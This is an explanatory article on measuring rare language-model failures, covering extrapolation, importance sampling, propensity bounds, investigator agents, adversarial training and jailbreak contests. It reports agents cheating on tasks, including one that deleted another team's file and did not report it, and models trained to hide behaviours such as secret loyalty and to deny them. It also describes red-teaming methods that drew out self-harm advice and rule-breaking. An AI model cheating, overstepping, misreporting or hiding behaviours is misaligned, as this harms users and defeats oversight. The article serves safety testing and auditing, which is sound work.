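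They found that the logarithm of the failure rate falls roughly in a straight line as $\alpha$ rises, once the rate is below 50%. Suppose a mixed model fails 40% of the time at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 4% at $\alpha = 0.65$. Extending the line to $\alpha = 1$ gives about one failure in 5,400 answers for the original model.

Pernice and Aranguri point out that no theory guarantees the straight line. If the slope in this example were 50% steeper beyond $\alpha = 0.65$, the true rate would be about 15 times lower than the estimate, and the tester would see nothing wrong in the measured points.

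The claimed 30-fold reduction in sampling also applies to ranking prompts, not to measuring their failure rates. Pernice and Aranguri took harmful prompts that produced no failures in 100 answers and tried to predict which would produce at least one failure in 100,000. Random sampling needed up to 30 times as many answers to rank the prompts as well as their method did. But a method that overestimated every rate tenfold could still rank the prompts perfectly. Pernice and Aranguri's method also beat importance sampling, but the comparison used the fully unsafe model, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues consider essential.

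Reichherzer and colleagues use the idea to test whether fine-tuning has made a model safer. In one of their examples, a model should compare two secret codes without revealing information through how long the comparison takes. A test of 2,000 answers typically finds no failures before or after fine-tuning, so it can't show whether fine-tuning helped. The researchers reverse the change fine-tuning made to the logits and keep going in the same direction, past the original model, until failures become common.

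They then need only one batch of about 1,000 judged answers, because the failures in it also reveal the slope of the line:

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\ln p_\alpha = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{d}{d\alpha}\ln P_\alpha(y \mid x)\ \middle|\ y \text{ is a failure}\right].$$

Here $\alpha$ measures how far the fine-tuning is reversed, $P_\alpha$ is the resulting model and $p_\alpha$ is its failure rate. The right-hand side is the average rate at which the failing answers become more likely as $\alpha$ increases, which can be computed from token probabilities. The formula gives the exact slope at that point, but the extrapolation still assumes a straight line.

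Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rates, which were as low as a few in 100,000. The same batch also gives an importance sampling estimate. On the longer coding tasks, extrapolation was more accurate when the less safe model missed many of the original failures, and importance sampling was more accurate when that model reproduced nearly all of them. The largest extrapolation errors were a factor of 8 too low and a factor of 5 too high. A tester doesn't know in advance which method will be more accurate, but a large gap between the two estimates is a warning that at least one is far off.

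### Which prompts to sample again

A tester with thousands of prompts may be unable to use even these methods on all of them. Broadwater and Broadwater use the results of a small test to decide which prompts to test further. In the first test, Qwen 2.5 7B answered each AIRBench prompt 5 times and never failed on 4,923 of the prompts. They trained a classifier on the wording and meaning of all the prompts and the results of this test, then used it to rank those 4,923 prompts.

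In the later test of 150 answers per prompt, 790 of these prompts produced a failure. The top tenth of the classifier's ranking contained 201 of them, or 25.4%, compared with the 10% expected from a random choice. For Gemma 3n E4B, the top tenth contained 18.7%. Choosing the prompts most similar to those that had already failed is much simpler and did almost as well on Qwen, finding 2.4 times as many failures as random choice, compared with 2.5 times for the classifier.

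The ranking makes better use of a limited budget, but about three quarters of the prompts with hidden failures were outside the top tenth. Some of the failures may also be false alarms. In a sample checked by a person, about one in five answers that the automatic judge counted as failures were acceptable, and a single false alarm in 150 answers is enough to put a prompt on the list.

### Prompts outside the test

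An elicitation probability applies only to the exact prompt measured. Angell and colleagues showed this with the 25 paraphrases of each request that they also used for their forecasts. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability that Phi-4 would comply rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst paraphrase. Wording also mattered in fresh random samples of 100 answers per request, where Llama-3.1-8B failed at least once on 11% of the original requests and 61% of their worst paraphrases.

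Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, vary the prompt and always choose the most likely token, so each prompt has only one answer. They turn random numbers into strings of tokens and use multilevel splitting to find strings that cause extremely long or repetitive answers. The method requires no access to the model's internals, and it worked on GPT-5.4, where they tested only for long answers. But the strings are nothing like a sample of what users type, and the researchers caution that the resulting probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in use.

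The other methods, however precise, measure only the prompts they are given and do not search for more dangerous ones. Like the forecasts across prompts, they miss any kind of attack not in the test set.

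## Language model failures found by people and by other models

People and other models can search for the dangerous prompts that a fixed test set leaves out. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) compared such a search with a random test of the same classifier. The researchers, at the AI safety lab Redwood Research, chose a task simple enough for contractors to recognise a failure.

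The system reads three sentences of a story and adds a fourth, which must not introduce a new injury to a character. A language model trained on fan fiction generates the sentence, and a classifier with 304 million parameters rejects it if it seems to describe an injury. A failure occurs when the classifier accepts a sentence that introduces a new injury.

Ziegler and colleagues trained the first classifier on 166,210 labelled snippets, each a story excerpt and its continuation. They then ran three rounds of attacks and trained a new classifier after each. In the first round, contractors wrote injurious snippets that the classifier accepted. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased these snippets. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it.

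To make failures rare, Ziegler and colleagues set the classifiers to reject any snippet with a score above about 0.2%. This also rejected around a quarter of harmless snippets, but people judged the filtered sentences almost as good as unfiltered ones. The random test used 100,033 new snippets, of which 2,447 described injuries.

| | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
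| Injurious snippets missed in the random test | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless snippets rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Average time for a contractor to find a failure, with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time for a contractor to find a failure, without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

At this rate, random sampling would need about 50,000 snippets to find one failure, while a contractor with the tool could find one in 13 minutes. Adversarial training doubled the contractor's time and had no visible effect on the random test.

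However, the random test had little chance of showing an effect. If training had halved the true failure rate, the expected number of misses would have fallen from two to one. With two misses, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about an eighth of the measured rate to 3.6 times it. Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* later concluded that adversarial training "didn't reduce the random failure rate", but the data cannot rule out a moderate change in either direction.

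### Why the two measures can move separately

The time a contractor needs to find a failure, unlike the failure rate, depends on how easily their methods lead to any part of the failure region, including parts that random sampling would practically never reach.

Suppose the classifier misreads one ordinary snippet in 50,000 and also fails on contrived wordings that make up one random snippet in a billion. If training removes 90% of the contrived failures, the overall failure rate falls by less than 0.005%, but contractors who rely on such wordings may need ten times as long to find a failure. If training instead removes all the ordinary failures, the rate falls by a factor of 20,000, but those contractors still find failures as quickly as before.

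Redwood Research suspects that something like the first case happened. The classifier may have learned to recognise signs of the contractors' examples without getting better at understanding injuries. Many contractors each used one simple trick repeatedly, and the researchers updated the classifier only once while contractors were using the tool. A classifier could therefore learn to resist a few tricks and remain vulnerable to others.

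The kind of failure also depended on the instructions. The researchers asked contractors to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping the snippet injurious, so most examples were borderline. In one, a father smiles with love at his daughter, who is in the afterlife. The sentence implies that he has died but doesn't state it.

After publishing the paper, a researcher used the same tool to look for a more blatant failure. It took about 40 minutes to find a sentence that the classifier accepted even though a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier's estimated probability of an injury was 0.10%. The rest of the sentence was a jumble of phrases about patrol vehicles and night-time spying, which the tool had helped the researcher choose word by word.

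This example proves that the classifier can miss an obvious injury, but it is weak evidence about how often that will happen, because the researcher could write the continuation as well as the story, and the language model would almost never produce that sentence. Ziegler and colleagues deliberately allowed such examples because they wanted to avoid any feasible failure. Many of these examples would be irrelevant to a developer concerned only with ordinary stories.

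### Models that write the prompts

Contractors are slow and expensive, and a gradient search like the one used on the two-spheres classifier often produces text that no user would type. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) instead trains a language model, the *investigator*, to write fluent prompts that make a target model produce a chosen response. The target in most experiments was Llama-3.1 8B.

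If $x$ is a prompt and $y$ the chosen response, the ideal investigator would produce each prompt with probability

$$P(x \mid y) = \frac{P(x)\,P(y \mid x)}{P(y)}.$$

Here $P(x)$ is the probability of the prompt as ordinary text, and $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the target responds to it with $y$. If one prompt is 100 times as probable as another but only a tenth as likely to produce $y$, the ideal investigator writes it ten times as often. Training rewards effective, fluent and varied prompts, and the combined objective is highest when the investigator matches this distribution.

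This is also the zero-variance distribution for importance sampling, and a trained investigator only approximates it. The measure of how natural a prompt is also comes from a language model's probabilities, which may differ from how often users type such prompts.

An investigator is hard to train when the behaviour is rare. If the target shows it once in a million answers, nearly every prompt the investigator tries earns a reward of zero, so it can't learn which prompts came closer to producing the behaviour. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, addressed this in *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models* (2025) with a *propensity bound*. According to 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, the bound gives a minimum for how often and how strongly a model's answers meet a criterion written in ordinary language.

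### How a propensity bound works

Chowdhury (2025), one of the developers, calls the propensity bound a variational lower bound, a type of bound that uses a second model to generate examples of the rare behaviour.

1. Let $h(y)$ be a score between 0 and 1 for how well an answer $y$ meets the criterion. The target's average score on a prompt $x$ is

$$p(x) = \sum_y P(y \mid x)\,h(y).$$

If the score is always 0 or 1, this is the elicitation probability.

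2. Draw answers from a *proposal model* $Q$, which shows the behaviour much more often, and reweight them as in importance sampling:

$$p(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim Q}\left[h(y)\,\frac{P(y \mid x)}{Q(y \mid x)}\right].$$

3. Take logarithms. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, so

$$\ln p(x) \ge \mathbb{E}_{y \sim Q}\left[\ln h(y) + \ln \frac{P(y \mid x)}{Q(y \mid x)}\right].$$

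Suppose only two answers count as harmful, and the target gives them with probabilities 0.00008 and 0.00002, so the true elicitation probability is 0.0001. If the proposal model gives each harmful answer half the time, the bound is 0.00008. If it gives only the less likely one, the bound is 0.00002. The bound is exact when the proposal model gives the two answers in the same four-to-one ratio as the target.

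Unlike an importance sampling estimate, the propensity bound is never above the true value, apart from noise in estimating the average of the logarithms, but it can be much too low. If the proposal model ever gives an answer with a score of zero, the logarithm is minus infinity, so the tester needs a score that stays above zero or a proposal model that avoids such answers.

*Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk about the method, explains that the proposal model gives the investigator a smoother reward. If a change to the prompt raises the probability of a harmful answer from $10^{-12}$ to $10^{-9}$, ordinary samples would contain no harmful answers before or after. The natural logarithm of the probability still rises by 6.9, so the investigator can learn from progress that is far too small to observe directly.

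Transluce used the bound to search for failures in versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek. 3Blue1Brown reports that the investigators found ordinary-seeming prompts to which models responded by encouraging self-harm. In one case, the investigator wrote as an anxious and depressed user, and Qwen advised the user to injure themselves. In another, Qwen 2.5 14B endorsed self-injury as a remedy for writer's block.

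These results are more worrying than the exploding eyes, because distressed people do write to chatbots. A simple test prompt about self-harm might still get a safe answer every time, since the model's behaviour can depend on the details of the user's situation.

### From one prompt to a kind of prompt

The propensity bound above applies to a single prompt. A bound on the failure rate across all users also depends on the probability that a user sends that prompt, which is usually tiny. If a prompt has 50 tokens and each has a probability of 0.1 given the ones before it, the whole prompt has a probability of $10^{-50}$. Even if the model always fails on it, this proves only that the overall failure rate is at least $10^{-50}$.

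The true rate may be far higher because thousands of similar prompts could cause the same failure. Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) therefore search for categories of prompts in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, published on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog. They test whether a model follows a written description of its intended character by searching for types of query, described in ordinary language, that reliably lead the model to violate that description.

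Rahn and colleagues argue that a category, unlike an optimised prompt, can be general enough to come up in actual use and specific enough to cause failures often.

A category is also easier to connect to a failure rate. If a category makes up a fraction $c$ of all queries and the model fails on a fraction $f$ of the queries in it, the overall failure rate is at least $cf$. Suppose one query in 100,000 belongs to the category and the model fails on 30% of these. A developer that receives a billion queries a day should then expect the model to fail on at least 3,000 of them. A random test of 1,000 queries would have only a 1% chance of including any query from the category.

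However, the developer must estimate both fractions from realistic queries. If a language model writes the examples for a category, they may be more extreme than real users' queries, and $f$ will be too high. The product is also only a lower bound, because the search may have missed other categories.

### When a search finds nothing

The result of an automated search depends on the searcher as well as the model under test. *Bloom*, a tool from Anthropic, generates conversations to test for a chosen behaviour. *BLOOM-WILT* modifies it so that the auditing model revises its strategy after seeing the scores from earlier conversations, and also changes how the target's answers are sampled.

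With these changes, the average score for encouraging self-harm rose from 51% to 100% on the same target model, Qwen3.5-4B. Across four models and eight behaviours, the new method beat the original auditor in 30 of 32 combinations. It also changed the safety ranking of the models, so a developer using the new scores might choose a different model.

The scores of 51% and 100% measure how well a particular auditor, with a particular budget, could get the model to encourage self-harm. They do not measure how often the model does so across all conversations about the subject.

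A tester who finds no failures can't easily judge how much confidence to take from the search without knowing how often such a search succeeds when there is a failure to find. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) provide a way to measure this in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 language models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. Asking the models directly does not reveal the behaviour.

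An investigator agent then examines each model with a chosen set of tools. Because Sheshadri and colleagues planted the behaviours, they know when the agent has missed one and can compare how well it does with different tools. A tester who finds nothing in an ordinary model cannot tell whether the model is safe or the search failed.

Suppose a tester thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and the search finds 75% of planted behaviours. If it finds nothing, the chance falls to about 6%. If the search finds only 10% of planted behaviours, the same result lowers the chance only to about 18%, so it is very weak evidence that the model has no hidden behaviour.

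This calculation assumes that real hidden behaviours are as easy to find as planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues varied how they planted the behaviours and how they trained the models to deny them, and included both subtle and obvious cases. This variety makes the benchmark more useful, but it still contains only behaviours that researchers thought of. If testers cannot produce a behaviour's trigger, such as convincing evidence that the year is 2032, every search that has to find a failing input could miss the behaviour.

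### Easy questions chosen because a model failed

Testers can also use a small search to build a test set, then measure failures on it as usual. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google researchers did this for a benchmark of questions that people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs at the front have no steam rising from them.

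The researchers first gave each candidate question to five models, four times each, and kept it only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. The question also had to be easy to explain and solve, and a wrong answer from a leading model had to seem absurd. The finished exam has 544 questions in 136 groups, each with an original question and three variations (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

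Of 18 models tested on the exam, the best five answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required correct answers across repeated tries and all variations of a question, the average for these five fell to 85.8%. Yet each of the five solved every group of variations at least once in several tries, so they could answer the questions, but not reliably.

Repetition alone would produce much of this fall. A model that is right 97% of the time and makes errors independently will get four answers in a row right 89% of the time. The consistency score is still useful, because someone who builds an automated process out of many simple steps needs all of them to work. A 3% failure rate on single tries understates how often such a process would fail.

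The exam cannot measure how often models fail on easy questions in general, because the researchers selected questions that were difficult for models. A model that fails on 3% of the selected questions might fail on 0.3% or 0.03% of the easy questions that people ask. The selection is also fairly noisy. If each of the five models gets a question wrong 1% of the time, there is an 18% chance that at least one of the 20 answers will be wrong, in which case the question can enter the exam.

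Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of wrong answers came from questions about visual perception, and that giving models more time to reason helped much less with these questions than with text questions. This weakness would count for little in a random sample of mostly text questions.

### Agents that cheat often enough to count

Some failures of current models are so common that a tester can find them by running a relevant situation a few times. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The researchers run each model in 25 scenarios, work out the share of runs in which it cheats, and average the results.

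The rates ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a file of about 9 gigabytes that another team was still using, then finished without reporting this.

If a model cheats in 62.8% of runs, three runs have a 95% chance of showing at least one case. About 370 runs are needed for the same chance when the rate is 0.8%. Neither case requires importance sampling or an investigator. The measured rates are too imprecise to justify the decimal places. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%.

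An average failure rate also doesn't show how failures are spread across scenarios. A model could average 0.8% by cheating in 0.8% of runs in every scenario, or by cheating in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. In the second case, a company whose agents do only that one kind of task would have a failure rate 25 times the average.

The language model used as a judge can also make mistakes. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses one to look for cheating in records of agents' reasoning and actions, and treats the cheating rates it finds as lower bounds because the judge may miss some cases. As in Gray Swan's test, the rates apply to tasks the testers chose, and an agent may have far more or far fewer opportunities to cheat in everyday work.

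### When an attacker chooses the prompt

A contrived failure matters once an attacker has a prompt that causes it, even if other users would send that prompt only once in a trillion conversations. The attacker can send it deliberately.

In March and April 2025, participants in a contest run by Gray Swan and UK AISI made 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules. Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 successes across 22 models, or about 3.4% of attempts. The Decoder reports that every system eventually broke its rules, and that the violations included illegal financial transactions and access to private data.

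In another contest in November 2026, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for the most resistant model to 11.4% for the least resistant. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 1,000 attempts for a 95% chance of breaking the most resistant model and 25 for the least resistant. These rates measure the effort an attack takes, which matters more to an attacker than the failure rate on ordinary prompts.

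But attempts are far from independent, and attackers differ greatly. The 4,508 participants in the November contest made 5.7 million attempts, of which 157,308 succeeded. Only 1,179 participants succeeded even once, though some of the others may have tried only briefly. A few average attackers could therefore find no failures in a model that a skilled attacker would break the same day.

Developers can limit repeated attempts by blocking accounts that make failed ones. If a developer blocks an account after 20 attempts, an attacker who succeeds on 0.3% of attempts has about a 6% chance of succeeding with each account. The attacker can still open more accounts, or practise on a similar model without this limit and then use only the prompts that worked.
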